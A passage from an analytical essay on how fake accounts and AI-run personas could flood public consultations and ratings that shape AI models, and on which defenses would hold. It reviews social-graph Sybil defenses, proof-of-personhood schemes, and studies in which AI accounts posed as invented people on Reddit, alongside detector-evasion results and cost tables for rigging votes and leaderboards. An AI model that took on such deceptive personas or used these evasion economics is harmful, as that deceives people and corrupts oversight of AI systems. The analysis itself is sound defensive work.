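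The theory predicts this failure. All five methods look for a narrow cut between the honest region and the Sybils, and an isolated Sybil with 155 real friends has no narrow cut around it. A random walk from an honest account can reach such a Sybil as easily as it reaches many real people, and perhaps more easily than it reaches an honest person with three friends in a remote part of the network. That could be why the scores fell below 0.5.

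The guarantees are also of little use here. SybilLimit's theory requires the number of attack edges to be well below *n*/log *n*, which is roughly 4 to 6 million for Renren's 120 million users, ignoring constant factors. The largest group of Sybils alone had nearly 10 million attack edges, though they may not all have existed at the same time. Even if the guarantee had applied, it would have allowed about ten Sybils per attack edge. Attackers on Renren used about 155 attack edges per Sybil, so this limit would not have stopped any of them.

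Capping votes instead of accounts, as SumUp does, would not help either. SumUp lets roughly one fake vote through each attack edge far from the collector. If each Sybil has 155 attack edges, an operator could cast one vote from every Sybil and use less than 1% of that allowance.

### How readily people befriend a bot

Renren's figures describe attackers the company eventually caught. In *The Socialbot Network* (2011), Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues attacked Facebook themselves, with approval from their university's ethics board. They created 102 fake profiles and used software to run them for eight weeks. The bots posted random quotations as status updates and sent 8,570 friend requests, of which people accepted 3,055.

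The bots first sent friend requests to 5,053 randomly chosen users, and 19.3% accepted. Requests from female profiles were accepted 22.3% of the time, compared with 15.9% for male profiles. People who already had many friends were more likely to accept. The bots then sent requests to 3,517 friends of their new friends, and 54.6% accepted. The acceptance rate reached about 80% among people who had the most friends in common with the bot.

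This result is a problem for defenses that assume attack edges stay scarce. Each attack edge made the next one easier to get, because a mutual friend made the fake account seem more trustworthy. Even random strangers accepted friend requests at about twice the 10% rate that had overwhelmed SybilLimit in simulations.

Facebook blocked only 20 of the 102 bots, after users had flagged them as spam. All 20 had female profiles. The researchers saw no sign that Facebook's automatic defenses had detected a coordinated campaign. They concluded that a social network such as Facebook is an ineffective source of trust for detecting Sybils in other systems. An AI developer that imported its participants' friendships would be using the network in this way.

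These friendships took little time to form. Suppose a consultation required every participant to have five links, and an operator wanted 100 Sybils to meet the rule using only links to real users. At an acceptance rate of 19.3%, the Sybils would need to send about 2,600 requests, or 26 each. Each bot in the experiment could send 25 a day, and about 86% of the first group of people who accepted did so within three days.

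However, a Facebook friendship is a weak form of trust, and SybilGuard required a stronger one. The experiment is evidence against any defense that treats ordinary online friendships as vouches, but it does not show that 19% of people would agree on a secret key with a stranger or vouch for one in a vote.

### Discounting the links of likely victims

Some people are more likely than others to befriend a fake account, and a defense can use this. In *Íntegro* (2015), Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues describe a system that tries to predict who these victims are, then reduces the weight of all their links before it ranks the accounts. An attacker can rewrite a fake account's profile but can't control how a real victim behaves, so the prediction should be harder to manipulate than a direct test for fakes.

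The system learns from people who have accepted or rejected friend requests from known fake accounts. On Tuenti, the most useful clues were how long someone had been a member and how many friends they had. Given one random person who had accepted a fake account's request and one who had refused, the classifier rated the person who accepted as the more likely victim 76% of the time on Tuenti and 70% on Facebook.

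Íntegro then spreads trust from the seeds much as SybilRank does, except that less trust flows along links with low weights. If the honest region mixes fast and the attack edges fall at random among the victims, the number of Sybils that rank level with or above honest accounts is on the order of

$$\log n \times \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{attack edges}} w(e)$$

where *w*(*e*) is the weight of an attack edge, between 0 and 1. SybilRank in effect gives every edge a weight of 1. If Íntegro gave 1,000 attack edges an average weight of 0.2, they would therefore do about as much harm as 200 did under SybilRank.

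In a replay of part of the Facebook experiment, with 65 bots and 748 attack edges, SybilRank's chance of ranking a real account above a fake fell to about 70% as attack edges were added, while Íntegro's stayed above 92%. But the bots were all friends with one another, with 2,080 friendships among them. They formed a tight cluster with an unusually large number of attack edges, unlike the scattered Sybils on Renren.

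Discounting attack edges would probably not have been enough on Renren. Even at a tenth of their weight, the largest group's attack edges would have outweighed the links inside the group by about seven to one.

Íntegro outperformed SybilRank in use on Tuenti. In February 2014 the researchers ran both systems on a snapshot of one day's active users, and estimated from samples that 95% of the 20,000 accounts Íntegro ranked lowest were fake, compared with 43% for SybilRank. In 2011 nearly all of the 50,000 accounts SybilRank ranked lowest had been fake. The two snapshots covered different sets of users, so SybilRank's figures aren't strictly comparable. But it may have done worse in 2014 because Tuenti had been using it in the meantime and had already removed the clusters it finds most easily.

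Like SybilRank, Íntegro does badly when an attacker befriends the seeds or people close to them. In simulations with fakes very near the seeds, it did slightly worse than SybilRank because trust that leaked to the fakes was less likely to flow back across the discounted links.

The greater difficulty for a consultation is that an AI developer has no records of who accepted requests from past fakes, as a social network does. The method also discounts a predicted victim's links with real friends. Since the predictions depend heavily on how long people have been members and how many friends they have, errors could disproportionately affect newcomers or people with many friends.

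### Simple rules about behavior

Renren's own defense made little use of the network's structure. Yang and colleagues found that Sybils differed from normal users in how many friend requests they sent, how many people accepted, and whether their friends knew one another. The clustering coefficient, which measures the share of pairs among a person's friends who are friends with each other, averaged 0.0386 for normal users and 0.0006 for Sybils.

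One rule flagged accounts that sent more than 20 friend requests in a set period, had fewer than half of them accepted, and had a clustering coefficient below 0.01. It caught 98.7% of the 1,000 labeled Sybils and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the normal users. A more complex machine-learning classifier did about equally well. Renren began using an adaptive version of the rule in August 2010 and banned about 100,000 accounts with it within six months.

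The 98.7% figure is weak evidence about Sybils that Renren had never found, because the labeled ones were accounts that its older methods had already caught. On a network of 120 million users, an error rate of 0.5% would also mean about 600,000 wrongly flagged accounts. The deployed detector may have done better. Renren received only about 1.5 complaints for every 100 bans, and nearly half of the complaints it checked came from Sybils, although some wrongly banned users never complain.

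Attackers can also adapt. The rule flags only accounts that meet all three conditions, so it would probably have missed most of the Facebook bots, which sent 25 requests a day and had more than half of their later requests accepted.

Alvisi and colleagues make a more hopeful argument, which is that such rules could push attackers back towards patterns that graph-based defenses can detect. Suppose real people accept 10% of a Sybil's requests, and the network flags any account whose acceptance rate is below 50%. A Sybil that sends 100 requests to real people gets ten attack edges. To bring its rate up to 50%, it must also send 80 requests to other Sybils that accept them all. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that real people accept and *T* is the threshold, the attacker needs

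$$\frac{\text{links between Sybils}}{\text{attack edges}} \ge \frac{T-p}{p\,(1-T)}$$

In this example the ratio is eight to one, close to the seven to one that Alvisi and colleagues give. The Sybils would then form a cluster with a conductance of about 0.06.

That conductance is much lower than the 0.97 on Renren, but still three times the estimated conductance of the Facebook network without any Sybils. Some groups of honest people would therefore look more suspicious than this cluster. At Renren's 26% acceptance rate, the attacker would need fewer than two Sybil links per attack edge, and the cluster's conductance would be about 0.21. At the 54.6% acceptance rate that the Facebook bots achieved with mutual friends, the attacker would need no Sybil links at all. Alvisi and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose and expect better behavioral tests to tighten it.

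Rules about friend requests work only where Sybils need friends. Wang and colleagues point out that Renren's detector would not work on Twitter, where a Sybil could send spam to any user without connecting first. Someone who runs fake accounts to rate a chatbot's answers doesn't need friends either. A developer would have to look for other behavior that distinguishes Sybils from real users, such as how often they rate answers and on which subjects.

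### Trusting only the core of the network

In *Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure* (2016), Schoenebeck, Snook and Yu assume that a random share *ρ* of honest people will befriend any number of Sybils, while everyone else always refuses. They make this assumption instead of limiting the number of attack edges.

They also assume that people have positions in a space with few dimensions, which might represent location, income or political views, and that any two people close together in this space are friends with probability at least *p*. The method starts from a group of neighbors assumed to be honest and accepts another nearby account if it has links to enough of them.

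Suppose the group has 100 members, *p* is 30% and *ρ* is 10%. An honest neighbor will have about 30 friends in the group, but a Sybil can have only about 10, because the other 90 members refuse it. A threshold of 20 separates the two, even if the Sybil has thousands of friends elsewhere. The method then repeats the test around people it has already accepted.

Since nobody knows which groups are free of Sybils, the method tries many starting points and keeps the accounts that enough of them accept. This works only if the number of Sybils is limited, because an attacker with unlimited accounts could build a complete second network. A single trusted seed removes the need for that limit, but then *ρ* must be smaller than about *p*³. If *p* is 30%, this means that fewer than about 2.7% of people can be willing to befriend Sybils.

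If the assumptions hold, the method very probably accepts no Sybils, but it also rejects real people outside the network's dense core. On a Facebook network of 4,039 people, the core contained 34% of accounts when members had to be friends with at least 10% of those close to them, and 19% when the requirement was 20%. On Epinions, a product-review site, the core contained only 2% of accounts even when the requirement was 5%.

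Schoenebeck and colleagues argue that a large and representative core is enough for many purposes, such as recommending products. A public consultation would have trouble getting a representative core, since people with few or scattered connections may want different things from an AI model. The researchers' experiments measured network structure and did not test the method on real fake accounts.

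The Facebook bots also cast doubt on the assumption about who refuses. About 19% of randomly chosen users accepted a bot, so the 10% setting would not have been safe, and the 20% setting would have had almost no margin. More seriously, people were much more willing to accept a bot once their friends had. A defense that relies on a fixed group of people to refuse would weaken as the attacker got others to accept.

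### Networks built to give each person one account

Some systems ask people to build a graph specifically to show that each person has only one account. These links should be stronger evidence than Facebook friendships because the people making them know what they are confirming.

BrightID is an open-source social-graph system. Gitcoin's *BrightID Universal Proof of Uniqueness*, a fundraising page, says that BrightID had verified more than 73,000 users and invited new ones to daily online meetings. The meetings make it harder to create accounts in bulk, but because they are held every day, the same person might attend more than once. The number of verified users doesn't show how many people had verified more than one account.

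Gitcoin, which raises money for open-source projects, used BrightID to help identify donors. Its matching funds reward projects that attract many separate donors, so someone with several accounts can direct more money to a favorite project. Alongside BrightID, Gitcoin's *How do you prevent Sybil attacks?* lists text-message checks, older accounts on the programming site GitHub, and some methods that Gitcoin keeps secret. Gitcoin also scored each donation by how likely it was to be part of a Sybil attack, but at that stage it acted only on the most egregious cases. A developer could similarly treat a BrightID verification as one piece of evidence among several.

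Cryptocurrencies that use the Duniter software limit how many newcomers each member can certify in a given time. A careless member can therefore admit only a few Sybils, whereas a careless Renren user could befriend any number. But Sybils that have become members can certify others, as expected from Douceur's argument about vouching.

As a made-up example, suppose a newcomer needs five certifications and each member can issue one a week. An operator who gets five Sybils accepted can use them to certify a sixth after one week. If every new Sybil helps certify the next ones, the operator will have more than 100 after 20 weeks. Duniter's limit on how far newcomers may be from other members would stop a long chain of Sybils, but not necessarily a compact group close to the people who certified the first five.

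## Do AI-run personas make attack edges cheap?

Attackers on Renren and test bots on Facebook won thousands of friends years before language models could hold a conversation, so ordinary online friendships were already easy to get. The stricter social-graph defenses count only links that take more effort to win, such as a vouch or regular conversation. Each of those used to take a person hours of work, but a language model can now hold the conversations. In experiments, language models have won people's trust through written messages, but no published trial appears to have measured how often real people unknowingly accept an AI-run persona's friend request or vouch for one.

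### The forecast

The best-known warning comes from Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across platforms.

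In their account, an operator's software maps a social network and picks a community. The personas join it, adopt its slang and concerns, and stay for a long time. They then promote the same view in different words, so that it seems to have wide, independent support. People judge what is normal partly by what their peers appear to think, so some real members adopt the view and repeat it. Older botnets could often be detected because they posted the same text at the same time, but a swarm can vary its wording and timing.

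For a graph-based defense, a persona's long stay in a community matters more than its propaganda, because members are more likely to befriend or vouch for a familiar name. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that swarms could work from the periphery of a network, where defenses based on conductance are weakest.

Schroeder and colleagues call these harms "conditional claims", and one of their examples is a reason for caution. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large Twitter campaign in 2016, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder's team thinks AI could overcome some limits of such human-run campaigns, including their cost and slow pace.

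In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst argue that swarms are already emerging. They point to 968 X accounts that impersonated Americans, part of a Russia-linked, AI-enhanced operation that the US Department of Justice disrupted in 2024. They also cite Doublespeed, a company that advertises a way to control thousands of social media accounts. These examples show that people build and sell the tools, but they don't establish whether many real users befriended the accounts.

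Some evidence also suggests that swarms have achieved little so far. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) notes that some covert campaigns with AI-written comments and fake personas failed to gain traction. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), a paper about Africa, still presented the infiltration of political communities as a plausible scenario rather than a documented event.

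### AI accounts on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost 4 million users. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind.

The team's abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of AI reply. The first came from language models that saw only the post. The second came from models that also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their past posts. The third came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. In each case the software drafted 16 replies and chose one, which a researcher checked for harmful content.

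Replies based on the post alone earned deltas 17% of the time, and adding personal details raised this only to 18%. The model trained on successful comments earned them 9% of the time, and human commenters 3%. This comparison may overstate the AI's advantage, because its replies were the best of 16 drafts and the human figure includes hasty comments. The team also excluded posts that had since disappeared, which were more than half of the 1,061. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 AI comments in total, and the 137 deltas they earned amount to about 8%. Even so, the two better versions outperformed about 98% of the community's regular commenters.

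According to the team, users never said they suspected that AI had written the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed examined 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed an invented identity, such as a profession or nationality. About 65% appealed to personal experience, which the accounts could not have had.

However, those comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so the accounts rarely commented twice in the same one. A delta means that one argument persuaded someone who had asked for arguments. That person might not have accepted the account as a friend, let alone vouched for it.

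Reddit's software also flagged the fake accounts more often than its users did. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, apparently a copy of a 404 Media article, reports that spam filters eventually hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts. An operator who needed personas to last for months would have lost most of them.

The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the community bans undisclosed AI comments, and the team told the moderators only afterwards. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes accounts that posed as a rape victim and as a trauma counselor. The researchers apologized for breaking the rules but argued that the importance of the topic justified it. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado,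 called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics Fiesler had ever seen. Reddit banned the accounts, and the lead researcher received a formal warning. After this dispute, few universities are likely to approve a covert test of friend requests or vouches, which may partly explain why nobody has published one.

### A week of conversation

A smaller experiment came closer to measuring the kind of trust that a vouch requires. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, 22 people texted two partners for a week. They thought both were human, but one was an AI agent. Participants trusted the agent more. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the agent and 18% for the human.

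With 22 participants, those percentages are about ten people and four people. The two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners had only six hours of training. Participants had also agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, whereas a stranger can ignore a message. The experiment therefore measured how well an agent can use a conversation without testing how easily it can start one. The result still weakens Yu's suggestion of counting only links between people who chat regularly, because an AI agent can now chat regularly too.

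Yu's other suggestion, counting links between people who make video calls, also looks weaker. The researchers interviewed 34 insiders from criminal groups that force trafficked workers to court victims online. At least three-quarters described the use of synthetic media, such as face-swapping software for brief video calls. All 34 said their groups used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages.

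None of the insiders described a group that had fully automated the weeks of trust-building. They said trafficked labor was still cheaper than paying for access to a language model. The researchers expect this to change as prices fall and police raid more compounds. Their agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed, so its results probably understate what an attacker could do today.

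### Choosing whom to follow

*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing a friend request. Its 1,265 participants rated political statements, read other people's responses and chose whom to follow. In one version, one of the six accounts they could follow was a bot that wrote accurate messages tailored to the participant. Over three rounds, 70.2% of participants followed the bot at least once.

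This figure partly reflects the requirement that everyone follow three of the six accounts, which gave a person choosing at random a 50% chance of following the bot in each round. About 38% of participants followed it in all three rounds and 32% in one or two, so the average rate per round was between 49% and 60%, at most slightly above chance.

Participants also knew that a bot might be present, and 51% said afterwards that they had interacted with one. The experiment suggests that people don't avoid a helpful bot, but it doesn't show that they prefer one to a person.

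### A more human-like network of bots

An operator also has to keep the personas from being detected, and the links among them can give them away. In earlier simulations of bots run by language models, most accounts had few links or none. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, built GraphMind to correct this. They trained a small language model on chains of follows between real Twitter users, then had 1,000 bots in 50 communities use it to decide whom to follow and how to interact. Two bots were on average 4.77 steps apart, close to the 4.7 steps that earlier research found between people on Facebook.

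Bu and colleagues mixed the bots with 1,000 real accounts from an existing dataset. The combined network has 41,375 links. They tested five detectors that use the social graph, and the table compares the results with those for two earlier simulations, OASIS and BotSim-24. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on GraphMind.

| Detector | Accuracy on OASIS | Accuracy on BotSim-24 | Accuracy on GraphMind |
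|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GCN | 80.5% | 72.7% | 61.9% |
| GAT | 70.7% | 80.3% | 76.8% |
| RGT | 76.3% | 82.3% | 73.5% |
| BotRGCN | 82.7% | 89.9% | 72.4% |
| S-HGN | 85.6% | 87.7% | 70.7% |

Four of the five detectors did worst on GraphMind. The paper also reports results for simpler detectors that use only account details, but most of those figures are identical to its figures for another dataset, which looks like a copying error.

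These detectors learn what bots usually look like, whereas defenses such as SybilRank measure how much trust reaches an account from known honest people. GraphMind's agents followed only each other, so no real person had to accept a follow. In effect, Bu and colleagues built a more convincing Sybil region, but building that region was never the hard part of an attack. Alvisi and colleagues had already assumed an attacker who could copy an entire Facebook network. However human the 1,000 bots' links looked, no trust from known honest people would reach them if no attack edges led to them.

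Researchers can also adapt detectors to AI-run accounts. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines profile details, posting patterns and two programs that estimate whether AI wrote an account's posts. Its detector was right 98.46% of the time on Fox8-23, which contains 1,140 AI-driven Twitter accounts and as many genuine ones, and 97.5% on BotSim-24.

This does not contradict the GraphMind results, because TRACE-Bot was trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest, whereas the detectors in the GraphMind study had been trained on an older Twitter dataset. TRACE-Bot has no published result on GraphMind, and a developer facing a new attacker would have no labeled examples to train on.

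TRACE-Bot's high scores may also depend on how other researchers assembled the datasets. Profile details alone matched the full detector's accuracy on Fox8-23 and exceeded it on BotSim-24, reaching 99%. Those details include the date an account opened, and the genuine accounts in Fox8-23 came from older collections than the bots. The detector may therefore have partly learned to tell old accounts from new ones. It also wrongly flagged about 1.8% of genuine users on Fox8-23, which would be roughly 175 people in a consultation with 10,000 real participants.

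### The price of an account and the price of an attack edge

An account with no real friends gives an attacker no attack edges, so its price is only part of the cost. Suppose an account costs *a* and wins *k* attack edges before the platform bans it. If approaching one person costs *c*, and a share *p* of people accept, then

$$\text{cost per attack edge} = \frac{a}{k} + \frac{c}{p}$$

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports that scammers pay $70 to $100 for the identities they use to set up dating and social media profiles. An $85 account adds $17 to the cost of each attack edge if it wins five, but only 55 cents if it wins 155, the average in Renren's largest group of Sybils. If a platform removed 21 of every 34 accounts before they won any friends, as Reddit's filters might have done, the cost per surviving account would rise to about $222.

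Language models can change *c* and *p*, though they don't make identity documents cheaper. For an ordinary friend request, *c* was already close to zero, but it could be the largest part of the cost of a vouch that requires a week of conversation. As a made-up example, if each conversation took $30 of a human operator's paid time and one person in ten then agreed to vouch, each vouch would cost $300 in labor. A language model that cut the cost of a conversation to $3 with the same success rate would lower the cost per vouch to $30. If four people in ten agreed instead, it would be $7.50.

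### How the acceptance rate limits attack edges

The limit that Alvisi and colleagues drew from rules like Renren's can also be used to estimate how much an attacker would gain from more persuasive personas. Suppose a Sybil sends *R* requests to real people, who accept a share *p*, and *S* requests to other Sybils, which accept all of them. If the network flags accounts with an acceptance rate below *T*, the Sybil stays unflagged only when

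$$\frac{pR+S}{R+S} \ge T$$

This rearranges to *S*(1 − *T*) ≥ *R*(*T* − *p*). The Sybil has *pR* attack edges, so as long as *p* is below *T*,

$$\frac{\text{attack edges}}{\text{links between Sybils}} = \frac{pR}{S} \le \frac{p(1-T)}{T-p}$$

The next table keeps *T* at 50%. Its last column gives the highest conductance the Sybils' cluster could have.

| Share of real people who accept | Attack edges per Sybil link, at most | Conductance, at most |
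|---|---:|---:|
| 10% (Alvisi and colleagues' example) | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 19.3% (random Facebook users) | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 26% (Renren) | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| 40% (hypothetical) | 2 | 0.50 |
| 45% (hypothetical) | 4.5 | 0.69 |
| 50% or more | no limit | 1 |

A small increase in *p* matters most when *p* is already close to *T*. Raising it from 40% to 45% more than doubles the number of attack edges allowed per Sybil link, and at 50% a Sybil needs no Sybil links. To defeat this rule on Renren, a language model would have had to raise acceptance from about one person in four to one in two.

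The network could respond by raising the threshold *T*. At 70%, personas that 45% of people accept would be limited to 0.54 attack edges per Sybil link, the same limit as for Renren's Sybils at the lower threshold. But real Renren users had an average acceptance rate of only 79%, so a 70% threshold would probably flag many of them too.

The limit also applies only to requests that a Sybil sends. A persona that people find interesting can wait for them to send requests, and those links don't count towards its acceptance rate. The Reddit accounts earned more than 10,000 points of "karma", the site's measure of reputation, so language models may be good at attracting attention.

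A developer that relies on vouches could estimate *p* for its own system without repeating the Zurich team's deception. It could ask some participants to agree in advance to occasional tests, much as companies send their staff fake phishing emails, and then have AI-run personas ask them for vouches. People who expect a test are probably more careful than others, so the result would underestimate *p*.

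## Can proof of personhood do what the social graph cannot?

An AI-run persona may be able to persuade people to vouch for it, but it can't attend an appointment or look into an iris scanner. Proof of personhood uses such checks to make sure each account belongs to a real person who has no other account in the same system. It can keep out personas with no person behind them, however many people have vouched for them. It does much less against an operator who pays real people to pass the check and then uses their accounts.

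### One account without a name

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) explains how such a check could work without revealing anyone's identity. A personhood credential certifies that its holder is a real person who has received no other credential from the same issuer, which could be a government, a company or a nonprofit.

Suppose Ana wants to join a consultation about a chatbot. She first enrolls with an issuer, which checks that she is a person and hasn't enrolled before. Her phone holds a private key, which is a secret number, and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys but never sees the private one.

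When Ana joins the consultation, her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof shows that she holds a private key matching some public key on the list, but not which one. Her phone also computes a pseudonym, roughly as follows:

$$\text{pseudonym} = H(\text{private key},\ \text{name of the consultation})$$

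Here *H* is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Ana tries to join again, her phone produces the same pseudonym, and the organizer's software rejects her. In another consultation she would have a different pseudonym, and nobody could connect the two, even if both organizers and the issuer pooled their records. Ten thousand enrolled people could therefore open at most 10,000 accounts, and the organizer would not learn any of their names.

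The issuer is the kind of central authority that Douceur thought a large system would need. Credentials also make bans last, because someone whose pseudonym is banned can't return under a new one, whereas an operator can usually replace a banned social media account.

The method hides only the credential. A website could still recognize Ana from her browser or her written comments. Lost phones are a harder problem. If the issuer kept no record of which key belongs to Ana, it can't cancel her old key, so giving her a new credential might leave her with two votes. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates, which would limit how long a lost or stolen credential worked but make everyone renew more often.

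### Passports and digital wallets

The cheapest way to check for duplicates is to rely on a government that has already done it. Many passports have a chip with data the government has digitally signed. Software can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the passport is genuine without disclosing the holder's name. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof-of-Identity*, Cerezo Sánchez (2019) proposed using passports and national identity cards to limit how many computers one person could run in a cryptocurrency network. US identity cards often lack such a chip, so websites ask for a photo or video of the card, which AI can forge.

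A digital identity wallet puts official credentials in a phone app. A 2024 EU regulation gave member states until the end of 2026 to offer one, and British Columbia already issues a credential similar to the kind Adler and colleagues describe. But an official digital identity isn't necessarily anonymous. Estonia's national card, for example, lets people sign contracts online but does not conceal who is signing.

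About 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite. Refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep a credential. By contrast, someone with two nationalities can hold two passports, so an issuer that checked only passport numbers would give that person two credentials.

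A government could also refuse credentials to its critics or create extra ones for its own agents. Because the proof hides which credential a person uses, an organizer could not tell an invented citizen from a real one. But the organizer would know which government issued the credential, so it could at least look for an implausible number of voters from one country.

### Iris scans

World, formerly Worldcoin, is the largest proof-of-personhood project. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded its developer, Tools for Humanity. People enroll at an Orb, a spherical device that photographs their face and irises, and receive a World ID if they haven't enrolled before.

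About 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, including roughly 1.1 million in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). The total is about one person in 460 worldwide. A random sample of 1,000 North Americans would probably include only two or three people who had signed up.

Larger totals for World include people who have not had a scan. In February 2026, the trade publication Biometric Update reported nearly 40 million app users and over 17 million verified people. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* found a similar gap in April 2025, when World reported 26.1 million IDs but only 12.35 million verified people. A developer that accepted unverified IDs would get little protection against Sybils.

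Although nearly everyone has an iris to scan, not everyone lives near an Orb, and several governments have stopped the scanning. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, reports that Hong Kong's privacy commissioner halted it in May 2024 after finding the collection of face and iris images excessive. A year later, Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the data it had collected there because the company had used cryptocurrency to induce consent.

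The Philippines followed with a cease-and-desist order in October 2025. BusinessWorld's *Tools for Humanity asked to stop operations* lists undue influence, poor transparency and excessive data collection among the grounds. In November, Thailand told the company to stop scanning and delete 1.2 million iris scans, according to The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* (2025).

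Tools for Humanity contests these findings. Daily Tribune's *Tech firm to appeal NPC privacy order* (2025) quotes a local operator as saying that World does not store, sell or buy biometric data. Biometric Update's *Thailand shuts down World iris scanning operation, orders deletion of biometrics* reports that the company's Thai arm paused scanning but planned to go to court.

Even if an issuer deletes the photographs, it must keep some record derived from each iris to recognize anyone who returns for a second credential. *The Orb's Eye*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, points out that people cannot change their irises as they can a password, so a leak of even a derived code could do lasting harm. It also warns that whoever controls the Orbs could track people across borders.

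World's operators could also list keys that belong to no real person. The company has published the Orb's design, but this doesn't prove that every device follows it. If OpenAI used World IDs to check participants in its own consultation, Altman would have an interest in both the consultation and the list of eligible voters. An independent audit of that list would be essential.

### Gatherings at a set time

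Credentials can also be issued at a "pseudonym party", where everyone gathers in person at the same time and each person receives one credential, with no documents or scans. People who can't attend get no credential, and a dishonest host could hand out extras. These gatherings have also remained small compared with World.

Idena, a blockchain project launched in August 2019, tried the same idea online. Everyone logged in at a fixed time and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed the same photos in two orders, only one of which made a sensible story. An unusually quick person might complete the test for two accounts, or very rarely three.

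Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) report in *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* that no bots created fake accounts by solving Idena's puzzles up to May 2022. Today's AI models could probably solve them, so an online gathering would now need a different test. But Idena's main problem came from people who passed the puzzles honestly.

### Real people without control of their accounts

Idena members repeated the test every one to three weeks and earned cryptocurrency, usually worth about $2 to $14 per round. To make buying an account risky, the project locked up a fifth of each account's earnings as a deposit. A seller who still had the private key could withdraw the deposit after the sale, which would cancel the account.

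Operators therefore paid people to keep taking the test, but held the private keys and collected the rewards themselves. One in Russia claimed to have found more than 500 participants, and one in Indonesia ran more than 1,400 paid accounts. Some operators altered the software so that participants never saw their keys. Idena added warnings to the test screen, but few people took back control of their accounts.

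Ohlhaver and colleagues inferred from public transaction records that, by May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts, and the three largest controlled about 19%. In the 31 largest groups, accounts acted at the same moment and sent their money to the same place, which suggested that one person held all the keys. Some members may have knowingly left their keys with a service they trusted, but the researchers found no advertising for such services and no complaints from their customers. Operators with about 14% of all accounts also admitted paying participants. One of the researchers founded Idena and another holds its currency, but they had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

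The operators had much less influence over votes. In March 2021, Idena began letting an operator openly combine accounts into a pool, which was cheaper to run than separate accounts but had only one vote. By May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts held about 61% of accounts but 2.4% of votes. This rule worked because the operators wanted money. An operator who wanted votes could have removed the accounts from the pool and run them separately, and each would have regained its vote after three rounds.

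World IDs have been sold too. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite a 2023 CoinDesk report that sellers on Chinese websites were offering verified accounts from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. Another article alleged a price of $30, which is not a measured average.

World has since introduced a check that compares a live selfie with the image the Orb took at enrollment. Someone who bought an account would then need the seller's face as well. But the seller could pass each check for a fee, much as Idena's participants did. World's new tool for Zoom meetings keeps a person verified for 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend this to 30 days. If a rating site used similar settings, someone could take the selfie and then let a language model use the account until the next check.

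### What a rented crowd would cost

If renting a credential costs *c* and an attack needs *k* accounts, the attacker pays *ck*. The table uses three rough prices: $2, the low end of what an Idena account earned in a round; $30, the alleged price of a World ID; and $100, the most World offered Filipinos for a scan, according to *NPC halts TFH biometrics collection* (Ronda, 2025). The values of *k* come from the attacks and examples discussed earlier.

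| Aim of the attack | Accounts | At $2 | At $30 | At $100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Push a borderline statement below the cutoff in a Polis vote | 3 | $6 | $90 | $300 |
| Plant a false headline in a small model, 20 ratings per account | 5 | $10 | $150 | $500 |
| Reverse a vote of 520 to 480 | 41 | $82 | $1,230 | $4,100 |
| Plant the headline, one rating per account | 100 | $200 | $3,000 | $10,000 |
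| Move a chatbot from second to first on a leaderboard, 100 prompts per account | 450 | $900 | $13,500 | $45,000 |
| Reverse the UK vaping consultation | 16,500 | $33,000 | $495,000 | $1.65 million |

These prices would stop most pranksters from attempting anything larger than the first two attacks, but an AI company willing to cheat could still buy first place on a leaderboard. Credentials offer the most protection against floods of fake responses. At $30 each, credentials for the 90,835 bots in the UK consultation would have cost about $2.7 million.

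Requiring credentials without also limiting ratings per account would inconvenience a developer's users for little benefit, as the two headline rows show.

A rented crowd is also harder to keep secret than one simulated by software. If each of 450 people had a 1% chance of reporting the scheme, the chance that nobody would report it is about 1%, compared with 97% for three people. But Idena's operators recruited hundreds of people without complaints reaching its forums, perhaps because the participants didn't know what their accounts were for.

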